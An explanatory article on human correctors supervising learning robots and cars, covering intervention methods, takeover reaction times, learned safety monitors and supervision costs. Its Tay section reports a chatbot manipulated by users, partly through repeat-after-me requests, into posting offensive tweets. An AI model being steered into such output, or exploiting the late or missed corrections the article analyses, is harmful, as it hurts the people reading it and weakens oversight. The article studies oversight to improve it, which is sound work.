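# Human correctors in learning loops: the limits of speed, consistency and attention

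## How a human corrector fits into a learning loop

A human corrector watches a learning system act and can block, replace or penalise its actions. This is common in robotics and automated driving, where a machine that still performs badly can break things or hurt people. Blocking an action or taking over is called an intervention. An intervention changes what happens at the time and, because it goes into the training data, how the system behaves later. The system acts, receives corrections or rewards, updates and acts again, and this cycle is called the learning loop.

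*π∗0.6*, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025), describes a general-purpose robot model trained on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections from people who took over by remote control while the robot worked. The trained robots fold laundry in real homes and make espresso on a professional machine. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate, but corrections were only one part of the method that produced these gains.

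### One turn of the loop

A car learning to drive on a two-lane road has a *state* at each moment, which consists of its position in the lane, heading, speed and distance to the next car. Its *action* is the next steering and speed command. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. The policy receives only the car's sensor readings, and the human corrector often knows more than those readings show.

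There are two standard ways to produce a policy. In *imitation learning*, a person demonstrates the task, and the network learns to reproduce the person's action in each recorded state. In *reinforcement learning*, the system tries actions, receives a *reward* (a number that scores the result) and shifts towards actions that bring more reward over time. On a real robot, the reward has to come from a person, a hand-written check or a learned model that judges every attempt, as Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*.

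Neither method is safe without help. An imitator has mostly seen good driving, so when a small error carries it towards the edge of the road it has no example of what to do there. A reinforcement learner with no prior knowledge has to try a disastrous action, or one much like it, before it learns to avoid it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, dealt with the second problem by putting a person between the learner and its environment, with Atari games as the test bed. Their cycle goes like this:

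1. The system observes the state and proposes an action.
2. The corrector looks at the state and the proposal.
3. If the proposal is tolerable, it goes through. If it is catastrophic, the corrector sends a safe action in its place, and the system gets a penalty where the reward would have been.
4. The software stores the state, the proposed action and a label that records whether the corrector blocked it.
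5. The learning algorithm updates the policy, and the loop starts again.

In this version, each action takes effect only after the corrector has checked it, which works in a game that the researchers can slow down. A moving car leaves no time for this check, so the command goes straight to the wheels and the corrector sees only its effects. Saunders and colleagues accept that their scheme rules out tasks that are fast by nature.

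### Answering afterwards, or taking the wheel

One way to ease the time pressure is to let the corrector answer later. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a procedure called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It first trains a policy to copy ordinary demonstrations. The policy then drives while the software records the states it reaches, and an expert later labels each state with the action the policy should have taken. The algorithm adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the combined set, and repeats the process. This gives the learner advice about the states it actually reaches, which are often ones a competent driver never visits.

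They tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space, so a steering error means a fall. More laps of human driving did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly identical and did not show the learner how to recover from its own mistakes. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, and after 15 rounds the policy stopped falling off. The training data had a similar gap in a second test, on Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from well back. Its imitator kept getting stuck right up against them, a position the expert had never been in.

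A person can label a state for DAgger an hour late and the label will be as useful for training as an immediate one, though it comes too late to stop the kart from falling. Labeling is also tedious. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm that receives 20 commands per second. Each attempt at a 30-second task leaves a person 600 states to label, and each label is a guess at a precise movement.

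The guesses can also be poor, because people steer by feeling how the vehicle responds, and a person whose commands never reach the wheels feels no response to them. Some versions of DAgger execute the expert's commands part of the time, switching at random between person and policy. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this is hardly better, because the switching feels to the person like lag in the controls, and people respond to lag by overcorrecting.

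Their alternative is human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger, in which the person decides when control changes hands. The policy drives until the corrector judges that the car has entered an unsafe region. The corrector then takes over, keeps uninterrupted control until the car is back in a safe state, and hands control back. Only the corrector's actions during these recoveries go into the training set, and after each round the algorithm trains a new policy on all the data collected so far.

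Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car weaving between simulated parked vehicles. The policy that only copied demonstrations had one collision and six road departures, the DAgger policy had one of each, and the HG-DAgger policy had none of either. The researchers acknowledge that these counts are far too small to settle anything, but HG-DAgger also did better in their simulations. They note in a footnote that the method is unsuitable wherever a person cannot quickly spot an unsafe situation and react to it, a time limit that DAgger's expert does not face.

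### Four uses of one takeover

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the learning car's right wheels are one metre from the edge of the road, the car is drifting right at half a metre per second, and the policy issues 20 steering commands per second. After 1.5 seconds the corrector takes over, steers back to the middle of the lane over the next two seconds, and lets go. The log then holds 30 drifting commands from the policy and 40 steering commands from the corrector.

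The takeover keeps the car on the road. It is also a demonstration, because the 40 steering commands show how to get back from the edge. HG-DAgger trains the policy to imitate those commands and discards the 30 drifting commands.

Those discarded commands led to the trouble, and a learning algorithm can penalise them. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a reward of −1 to the last step before an intervention and 0 to steps that provoke none. Reinforcement learning then identifies which earlier actions tend to end in a takeover. The reasoning is that spotting a mistake is easier than fixing it well. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a crash, the policy should learn to avoid such situations rather than copy the braking. The corrector no longer has to steer well but does have to intervene at the right times, because the method assumes that people step in more often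 when the policy is doing badly.

The fourth use draws on the time when the corrector does nothing. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) treats non-intervention as a sign that the driving is "good enough". Its method sorts the log into good-enough steps, bad steps just before a takeover, and corrective steps to copy. The paper compares this method with HG-DAgger on a one-tenth-scale car taking a sharp right turn. HG-DAgger needed fewer human commands before the car stopped crashing (223 against 311), but the car then weaved about, which makes sense because a policy trained mostly on recoveries will keep steering as if it needed to recover. On a measure of jerkiness, HG-DAgger's steering scored 0.0217, against 0.0135 for the method that also learned from non-intervention and 0.0114 for a human driver.

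The absence of a correction is an imprecise signal, though. Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad and everything earlier as good enough. Under that rule, the first 15 of the car's 30 drifting commands would be marked good enough because the corrector had not reacted yet.

### Late, inconsistent and missed corrections

The intervention delay is the time between the system's first mistake and the intervention, which is 1.5 seconds in the example. The point of no return is the last moment when an intervention can still prevent the harm. If the car drifts another eighth of a metre after the corrector turns the wheel, that moment comes at 1.75 seconds. A corrector who intervenes at 1.9 seconds cannot keep the car on the road, but HG-DAgger would still store the emergency steering that follows as something to imitate.

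A late correction can teach a robot a bad habit, even if it comes in time to rescue the task. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of correcting a real robot arm on four household tasks. In one, the operator watched the arm and stepped in when an error happened or looked likely. In the other, the operator wore a headset that showed the arm's next 1.5 seconds of planned motion in the workspace, and stepped in before the error. Policies trained on the early corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements, in which the arm backs off and tries again although nothing has gone wrong. When the algorithm only copied the corrections, early ones did not reliably raise the success rate. The arm folded a towel in 10 of 25 trials, against 12 with ordinary corrections, and put a lemon in a drawer in 9, against 5. The experiment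 therefore gives clearer evidence that late corrections teach unnecessary movements than that they lead to more failures.

People may also correct late partly by choice. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm. On average, the robot's action at the moment of takeover was hardly worse than its actions at other times. Takeovers differed in that progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding stretch. These people seem to have waited to see whether the robot would recover, which is reasonable with a slow arm but much less so with a car. Penalizing only the final step before takeover may therefore penalize an action that was no worse than those around it.

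An inconsistent corrector produces contradictory data. Suppose she takes over when the car is 70 centimetres from the edge on Monday but lets it get as close as 30 centimetres on Tuesday. Driving 50 centimetres from the edge then counts as bad in Monday's data and good enough in Tuesday's, and no policy can satisfy both.

A missed correction occurs when the corrector lets a harmful action through. For example, she glances at her phone while the car runs onto the shoulder, and it returns to the road by luck. How much this harms the learning depends on how the algorithm treats the lack of an intervention. HG-DAgger stores nothing, so it only misses a training example. RLIF records a reward of 0, the best available, and Spencer's method labels the excursion good enough. A false alarm, meaning an intervention against an acceptable action, has the opposite effect. If the corrector intervenes when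 the car is only moving over to avoid a pothole, RLIF penalises the car for that move.

### When the last moment is too late

The drifting car is an easy case because turning the wheel can correct it until almost the last moment. Saunders and colleagues call such harms "locally avoidable". They contrast these with the video game Pong, where a player about to lose a point often can't prevent it because the mistake happened hundreds of frames earlier. They allowed only locally avoidable catastrophes in their experiments, so that the corrector didn't need to be good at the game and only had to see trouble coming and choose an action that would avert it.

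Some driving errors can still be corrected at the road's edge, but others have to be corrected earlier. If a car enters an icy bend too fast, steering at the road's edge won't save it. The driver needed to brake before the bend, when the car was still in the middle of its lane and looked fine. In robotics, a state from which a vehicle will eventually hit something whatever it does is called an *inevitable collision state*, a term that *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) takes from Fraichard and Asama.

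Half a second can be too little time to prevent a collision. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a driving benchmark, inserts objects into a car's path at varying times before impact. With half a second's warning, emergency braking could not have prevented between 22% and 28% of the collisions, depending on the dataset. With the longer warnings tested, braking was always enough. The calculation leaves out swerving, but it also leaves out human reaction time, which would reduce the time available to brake.

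To prevent harms such as crashes, the corrector has to judge what is about to happen, and the interface can help by showing a forecast. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, display the car's predicted path in a driving simulator so that the person can step in before a crash or a road departure. The algorithm then applies that one intervention to a run of predicted future states, assuming that the same correction would be right in all of them. A longer run covers more of the dangerous states further along the path, but it can also teach the correction in places where the person would have done something else.

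## Reaction time and corrections that arrive late

A correction can prevent harm only if it reaches the machine in time. The corrector has to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do and move her hands or feet, and then the command has to travel to the machine. The timing condition is that all of this fits into the time that is left:

*noticing + deciding + acting + transmission < time left before the point of no return*

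The corrector has 1.75 seconds from the start of the car's drift to act, or 35 steering commands at 20 per second. If the corrector takes three seconds, 60 commands go through and the car ends up half a metre past the edge.

The delay in a correction begins when the system makes its mistake, which is often before anyone could see it. Many robot policies plan a short sequence of movements at a time, and Jiang and colleagues point out that the arm may carry out part of a bad sequence before the operator can see where it is heading. Transmission adds almost no delay for a person in the driver's seat, but a remote operator sees the scene late and her command also arrives late.

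### Measured reaction times

Most of the evidence on human takeovers comes from automated driving. Researchers put a person in a self-driving car, usually in a simulator, and let the car reach a situation it can't handle. They measure how long the person takes to steer or brake after the alert, or after the event if there is no alert. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. The studies yielded 520 average take-over times, one for each group and condition.

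The mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds, enough time for 54 commands at 20 per second. The standard deviation was 1.45 seconds, and the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Individual people vary more than this, because each of the 520 figures is a group average.

The extremes mostly reflect what the drivers had to do. In one experiment, drivers who only had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. The 19.79-second average comes from drivers who had a 60-second countdown and saw no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing how fast drivers can intervene from how fast they want to. When there is time, people check the mirrors and settle into the seat before they take over.

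The table gives the differences that Zhang and colleagues found when a single study compared two conditions.

| Comparison | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| A long time available, against a short time | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, against not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic around, against an empty road | +0.49 s |
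| A hands-free visual task, against no task | +0.29 s |
| An alert the driver could anticipate, against a surprise | −0.54 s |
| Any alert, against none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, against the first | −1.00 s |
| Alert by sound or vibration, against a visual alert only | −1.41 s |

Some rows of the table rest on very few studies, including those on closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of alert. The sizes of the effects also depend on the method of analysis. In a statistical model that adjusts for the other conditions, a driver who hears an urgent alert while doing a hands-free visual task takes 2.15 seconds to respond. Holding a device raises this to 2.71 seconds, an increase of 0.56 seconds, compared with 1.33 in the table. With little urgency, the same model gives 3.43 seconds. Holding a device and low urgency both slowed drivers in every analysis Zhang and colleagues ran,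 while age had no consistent effect.

Holding a device slows a driver's response partly because the driver has to move their arms before taking control. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving the arms back to the driving position took longer than perceiving and understanding the alert. A corrector who keeps her hands on the controls avoids one of the slower steps.

It is unclear how well these numbers apply to someone supervising a learning system. Only 34 of the 520 averages come from conditions with no alert, but the corrector in HG-DAgger gets no alert and has to spot the problem herself. The studies also leave out people who never responded, which makes the averages too low. Most of the studies tested each participant in several conditions, and practice makes people faster.

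Other differences suggest that a corrector could react faster. A corrector is supposed to be watching, like the driver of a partly automated car, and the average for such cars was 2.14 seconds, against 2.80 for cars that let the driver do something else. Times from real cars can also be shorter than times from simulators. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) calculated a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

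An attentive corrector probably takes one to three seconds to respond, which is enough time for 20 to 60 commands. The drifting car's limit of 35 commands falls near the middle of that range, so whether the correction arrives in time would depend a good deal on who is watching and how closely.

### Why the slowest responses matter most

A single response that is too slow can cause a crash, so average response time is a poor guide to safety. Zhang and colleagues note that their analysis of averages cannot give the likelihood of a crash, because accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

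Take-over times also have a long tail of slow responses. Liang and colleagues warn that a system designed around the average will give many drivers too little time. They cite an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which young drivers with no other task responded to an urgent audible alert in light traffic. Their average take-over time was 2.58 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.97 seconds.

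If individual times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for data with a long upper tail, about 43% of responses would be slower than the average, and one in a thousand would take more than 7.4 seconds. A system that allowed five seconds, nearly twice the average, would still get about 23 late responses in every 1,000 takeovers. A corrector who trains a policy over thousands of interventions would therefore be late many times, even if she is skilled and never looks away.

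Take-over times vary more in conditions where they are longer on average. Across the studies in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the correlation between the average take-over time and its standard deviation was 0.82. A distraction such as holding a phone is therefore likely to make very late responses more common as well as raise the average.

Researchers on automated driving allow for the slowest reactions by giving the driver more time. Liang and colleagues split the time between the alert and the system's limit into the expected take-over time and a buffer. The buffer covers slow responders as well as the manoeuvre itself, since take-over time is measured only up to the first deliberate touch of the wheel or brake. The recommended totals in the experiments they tabulate range from 5 to 15 seconds. From most of these experiments they calculate an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, more than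 twice the average take-over time of 2.65 seconds.

Drivers may mistake a very early alert for a false alarm and ignore it, so Liang and colleagues favour a time allowance that adapts to the driver and the situation. Such an allowance isn't possible when a car goes off the road in under two seconds, unless the designers slow or pause the system.

### Matching late feedback to the right action

Delay also causes trouble in training, even when the task itself doesn't require a quick response. By the time a person reacts to a bad action, the system has taken several more, and the learning algorithm has to determine which action the person was reacting to.

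Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, addressed late corrections with a method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A person watches the system and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The system learns to predict these key presses and picks the action with the highest predicted approval.

They tested it on two games. In Tetris, the system took less than one action per second, so the trainers could judge each one. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up speed, it took a new action about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge each action individually.

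For fast tasks, TAMER spreads the credit from each key press over several recent actions. Each action's share is the probability that the person was responding to it, based on an assumed distribution of human delays. For Mountain Car, the researchers assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. Suppose each action lasts 0.15 seconds and a key press arrives just as one ends. That action began too recently for a human reaction, so it gets no credit. The action before it ran from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds before the key press. Only 0.1 seconds of that falls within the 0.4-second range of possible delays, so it gets a quarter of the credit. The two actions before that get three eighths each.

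This rough division worked well enough. With 19 people as trainers, the TAMER systems beat a well-tuned reinforcement learner for the first five attempts at Mountain Car. After that, the two performed about equally.

Later systems kept the idea but assumed a wider range of delays. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network that learned from the screen images of an Atari bowling game, and assumed delays of 0.2 to 4 seconds. After 15 minutes of feedback, the system bowled better than people did. But a range that wide makes feedback on single actions less accurate, because at 20 actions per second it would spread one key press over 76 actions.

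*GUIDE* (2024) replaced separate key presses with a continuous rating and trained a model to imitate the person's ratings. Its successor, *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), compares ratings only within a short window of time, because people's standards shift during training.

Takeovers are harder to match to the right action than key presses. TAMER's trainers were trying to respond at once, so their delay was mostly reaction time and a fixed range could describe it. A corrector may take over late because she was distracted or was waiting to see whether the system would recover. When the trainer presses nothing, TAMER skips the update, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention or left. A method that treats silence as approval lacks this protection, so when a corrector is late, it treats the mistakes made before she takes over as approved.

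### Learning from takeovers that come late

In *Learning from Interventions*, the original account of Expert Intervention Learning, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues assume that the expert takes over as soon as the system leaves the region of good-enough behaviour. They marked the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad because their small car planned 15 steps ahead, about three metres, and those steps usually lasted much longer than the expert's reaction time. If the expert takes over late, 15 steps may be too few.

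HG-DAgger does not depend on such a rule, but it learns only how to recover. Spencer and colleagues prove that a policy can copy an expert's recoveries almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that require them. Late takeovers make this worse because the recoveries start from more extreme positions and may be rougher. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

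One simple remedy is to shift the labels back in time. *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) describes a model trained to flag mistakes by a two-armed sandwich-making robot, using the moments when an operator took over as training labels. The paper calls the takeover a lagging indicator and labels the robot as failing from 1.5 seconds before each one. Training leaves out the 3.5 seconds before that, because it is unclear whether the robot was still doing well.

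After these labels were added to a set of hand-made ones, the model flagged 95% of mistakes before the operator reacted, up from 35%, with the same rate of false alarms. Its median lead over the operator was 2.4 seconds. Only operator takeovers counted as mistakes in this test, so problems that the operators missed were left out. Sa and colleagues also report that their model lags the true failure by several seconds, which suggests that the operators reacted even later. The operators' delay was probably much longer than a pure reaction time, and a fixed shift of 1.5 seconds can correct for only part of it.

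### A model of the late corrector

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, model the delay. They represent the corrector's internal sense of how bad each action is as a cost. In their model, she takes over when the total cost over a window of recent steps exceeds her threshold, α. A single very bad action can be enough. An attentive corrector has a low threshold and steps in after small errors, while a distracted or trusting one has a high threshold and lets more error build up.

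Suppose each drifting command in the car example has a cost of 0.1 and the corrector's window covers about 30 commands. With a threshold of 1, she takes over after 11 commands, or roughly half a second, and with a threshold of 2.5, after 26 commands, or 1.3 seconds. With a threshold of 4, she never takes over, because the total cost within the window cannot get much above 3.

This model measures lateness by how much error has built up, so it is a better fit for a corrector who waits, hoping the error will correct itself, than for one with slow reflexes. A strict corrector with slow reflexes would let through little error when the car drifts gently and a lot when it swerves.

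The learning algorithm has no direct access to the corrector's internal costs, so Zhu and colleagues infer them by comparing short stretches of driving. Suppose stretch A ended in a takeover and stretch B did not. A's total cost must have been above the threshold in force at the time, and B's must have been below the threshold in force during B. If A's threshold was at least as high as B's, A was certainly worse. If A's threshold was lower, either stretch could have been worse, because a lenient corrector may have let B get very bad without stepping in.

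A neural network then learns a cost for each action such that the totals agree with these comparisons. If C(A) and C(B) are the learned totals, the predicted probability that A is worse than B is

*e^C(A) / (e^C(A) + e^C(B))*

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise comparisons into scores. Training adjusts the costs until stretches known to be worse get a high probability. Nobody has to say which step in stretch A was the mistake. A harmless action will also appear in many stretches without a takeover, which lowers its cost, while a harmful one will keep appearing before takeovers.

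The network also trains on altered copies of the expert's actions, with the size of each alteration as the target cost. Finally, the policy learns to copy the expert wherever the expert was in control and to choose low-cost actions everywhere. Zhu and colleagues call the method Learning from Delayed Intervention, or LfDI.

The comparisons need an estimate of the threshold for each takeover. Zhu and colleagues get it by asking the corrector afterwards to choose one of four levels:

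1. The system had made a minor mistake, such as a small deviation.
2. It had made a serious mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within ten steps.
3. It was about to fail unless someone intervened immediately.
4. It had already crashed, or the takeover came too late to prevent failure.

### Tests with human correctors

Zhu and colleagues had people supervise a driving policy in three simulated tasks: a busy four-lane highway, a roundabout and a left turn across traffic. They asked the supervisors to tolerate more error as the policy improved, to imitate the way trust grows. But much of the delay did not come from this instruction. Sometimes supervisors did not react in time, and sometimes they saw a mistake developing slowly and waited to see whether the car would recover. In some cases they took over and the car still crashed.

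The table shows the termination rate, the share of runs that ended because the car hit another vehicle, left the road or drove on the wrong side. The last column is for Expert Intervention Learning, the method that treats non-intervention as approval.

| Task | LfDI | HG-DAgger | Expert Intervention Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.34 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Roundabout | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Left turn | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

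On the highway, the policy trained by Expert Intervention Learning drove fastest and failed every time. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to an overly optimistic cost function, because the method treats uncorrected steps as good and a late corrector leaves many bad steps among them. This explanation is plausible, but it does not account for the other two tasks, where the same method failed slightly less often than HG-DAgger. Treating uncorrected steps as good therefore does not always do serious harm.

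The advantage of LfDI is also smaller outside the highway task. Zhu and colleagues collected over 2,200 interventions on the highway task, more than in any other experiment, and suggest that the method benefits from having many late takeovers. On the left turn, other simulated cars often crashed and blocked the junction, which limited how well any policy could do.

Part of the highway result comes from extra data, because LfDI also learned from unsupervised runs, which HG-DAgger cannot use. Without those runs, its termination rate was 0.50, still far below 0.85. The correctors' answers about lateness also mattered. When the researchers replaced them with the tolerance level they had asked for, the rate rose to 0.58. People therefore have to judge their own lateness fairly well, and the same person may judge it differently on another viewing.

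LfDI needs both the comparisons between stretches of driving and the training on altered expert actions. The policy failed in 99% of runs without the training and in 84% without the comparisons. One of these parts depends on the corrector acting well once she is in control, and Zhu and colleagues assume that she does. Data from Teegavarapu and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption. In their simulated robot tasks, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, even though all the participants had experience controlling robots remotely.

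### A test with a simulated expert

The driving tests compare learning methods, but every method had to work with late takeovers, so the tests do not measure how much harm the lateness did. To measure that harm, Zhu and colleagues varied the delay and kept the method the same.

The task was to control a simulated humanoid, which is too hard for a person, so a trained expert policy served as the corrector. A formula determined when it stepped in, based on how far the learner's action was from the expert's. The researchers trained HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size that differed in average delay.

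The policy earned an average reward of 4165 with low delay, 3714 with average delay and 3343 with high delay, a drop of about a fifth from low to high. The termination figures also got worse, rising from 2.14 to 4.33 to 6.69. The paper gives no unit for them, and they can't be rates between 0 and 1 like those in the driving tasks, so only their direction is informative.

This is the most direct evidence that late corrections teach less than prompt ones, because each case used the same amount of expert data. It comes from one task and a programmed expert that never gets tired or flustered. The result also goes against the reasonable argument that a late corrector helps the policy learn by letting it reach more varied situations.

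In a driving simulation with a programmed expert, Spencer and colleagues found that a corrector who steps in too readily slows learning, because the learner never reaches the situations it needs to learn about. A corrector who tolerates too much gives the learner neither corrections nor demonstrations. An intermediate tolerance worked best, so a corrector should respond promptly to real mistakes but not react to every imperfection.

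LfDI recovered some of the loss. On the high-delay humanoid data, it scored 3863, against 3344 for HG-DAgger. HG-DAgger scored 4165 with prompt corrections, so on this task a faster corrector helped more than a better algorithm.

### Tay, a live system stopped late

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and it soon began to post racist and otherwise offensive messages. Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours, according to the BBC's report *Tay*. That was too late for the tweets that people had already read and shared. The account had posted more than 96,000 tweets by then, according to Wikipedia's article *Tay (chatbot)*. That is more than one per second on average, so a single person could not have read each tweet before it went out.

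People often describe Tay as a machine that learned bad behaviour from its users. The BBC reports that Microsoft designed Tay to learn from its conversations and that some users deliberately fed it racist material. In its apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft called the tweets unintended and blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability.

However, the technology news site Neowin reported that some of the hateful tweets came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. It is unclear how many of the offensive tweets resulted from learning, so the case is weak evidence about how uncorrected mistakes affect later behaviour, though it is good evidence of the damage a live system can do before anyone stops it.

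## How much watching a single learner needs

Saunders and colleagues say that people watching Tay in real time could have prevented the harm. Their Atari experiment gave the first careful estimate of how much of this watching a single learner needs.

### Four and a half hours of Atari

Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose outcomes to count as catastrophes. These were the learner's paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, and the learner shooting its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. Learners that played without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

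The supervised version had three stages:

1. For about 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked catastrophic actions. Two of the researchers did this job themselves.
2. The researchers paused the game and trained a neural network to imitate the blocking decisions. This learned monitor gave each proposed action a score, and the software blocked any action that scored above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold low enough to catch every catastrophe, at the price of some false alarms.
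3. The monitor took over from the person, and the learner trained for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

In Pong, the monitor replaced each blocked action with "up". In Space Invaders, it left the learner's movement unchanged but removed the shot.

The learners had no catastrophes in either game and still learned to play well. The Pong monitor also worked on learners it had not trained with, including one the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In a third game, Road Runner, the catastrophes were more varied and the monitor let some through.

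### Why the blocking had to be permanent

The researchers tested whether a large penalty could replace the laborious work of blocking every catastrophe. Their comparison learner received penalties but could carry out its catastrophic actions. In Pong, a person blocked this learner at first and then stopped. The penalty was 46 points larger than the most the learner could earn in a game, so entering the zone was never worthwhile. The learner caused far fewer catastrophes than one without oversight, but the rate levelled off above zero.

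The researchers attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier learning as it trains on new data. The Pong learner updated its policy after every 20 steps of play. Once it had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, its recent play contained no penalties, so the updates no longer reinforced the lesson. The probability of moving there could then drift upwards until the learner tried it and received the penalty again. In the interview *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders applies this to a self-driving car, which would eventually forget not to run people over and would have to run over a few more to relearn it.

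The researchers checked this explanation on the Pong learner that had trained with blocking. They counted how often it still tried to enter the zone, with learning on or off. They also varied how it chose its actions, because a learner that picks actions at random according to its policy's probabilities will sometimes make a bad choice by chance. The table gives attempted catastrophes per game.

| How the learner chose actions | Learning on | Learning off |
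|---|---|---|
| At random, from the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Chance does not appear to be the main cause, since removing it while learning was on made the attempts more frequent. Turning off learning reduced them in both rows. The researchers also found that, after the learner had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3.

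This is good evidence of forgetting, but only for one game and one learning algorithm. The Space Invaders comparison is weaker evidence, because the algorithm there limited every reward to between −1 and 1. With that limit, the penalty could not outweigh the points from a whole game, so the learner may have had an incentive to accept it.

A person or a program therefore had to check every action the Pong learner took for as long as it kept learning. The learned monitor could do this because its own training was finished, so no further updates could make it forget.

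### The cost formula

In this scheme, the person can leave once the monitor has seen enough catastrophic actions to recognize them. Saunders and colleagues turn this into a formula:

*human time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed*

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation on average. One observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the monitor needed 120 examples of catastrophes, so the person had to watch for 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. That many examples were enough because the forbidden zone was simple. Catastrophes were frequent because the learner was new and kept steering into the zone.

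After about 200,000 frames, the learner had mostly stopped doing this, and only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. If the researchers had started with a learner that was already this good, the person would have needed 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds to teach the monitor where the bottom of the screen is. That is about 111 days without a break, or 333 working days of eight hours each.

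A safer learner takes more human time to supervise, because the monitor needs the same number of example errors but the person has to watch far more safe play to collect each one. Saunders and colleagues point out that faster learning can make this worse, since a quick learner soon stops making the errors that the monitor needs.

Blocking can make the useful errors rarer. In Space Invaders, the learner starts at the left of the screen. After the person blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and for many games never went near the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting examples at all three barriers would take 70 hours of labelling. They avoided this by starting some games with the learner in the centre or on the right.

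A faster corrector would help only up to a point. Saunders and colleagues assume that a person needs at least 0.1 seconds to judge an observation. At that speed, the 111 days would fall to 14.

Some catastrophes also take a learner a long time to reach. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player can die by walking off a ledge, and the ledges are spread over many rooms. The researchers estimated that the learning algorithms of the time might need 100 million frames to reach all of these rooms, and that a person would need at least a year to watch that many frames. At 0.8 seconds per frame, as in Pong, watching would take about two and a half years without a break. The researchers concluded that their method would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to more complex environments.

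### Training a robot in an afternoon

Robots now learn useful skills under human supervision in a few hours, which seems to contradict this conclusion. Many 2026 papers use the HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning) system as their point of comparison. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes using it to train robot arms on jobs such as pushing a memory card into a motherboard and assembling an IKEA shelf.

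A person first records 20 to 30 demonstrations and spends about five minutes collecting examples for a model that detects success. The robot then practises while the person watches, holding a 3D mouse. The person takes control when the arm gets stuck or is heading for a state it can't recover from. Half of each training batch comes from the stored demonstrations and corrections, which should make it harder for the policy to forget them.

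HIL-SERL reached 100% success on every task, in 100 trials for most of them. Ten of the tasks used human corrections during training. Nine of these took 1 to 2.5 hours to train, and the tenth, fitting a timing belt onto pulleys, took six, for a total of 21.5 hours. The corrections were worth the effort on the precise tasks. Success fell to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on the car dashboard task when training used no corrections but 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 or so.

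These numbers are much smaller than 111 days, partly because the robot learns more efficiently. It starts with a vision network already trained on other images, and it reuses old data. But the person's task is also easier. The robot's low-level controller limits what the arm can do, so even random movements are reasonably safe, and the robot can simply retry a failed insertion. Saunders and colleagues wanted no catastrophes at all, while HIL-SERL can fail many times as it learns a good policy.

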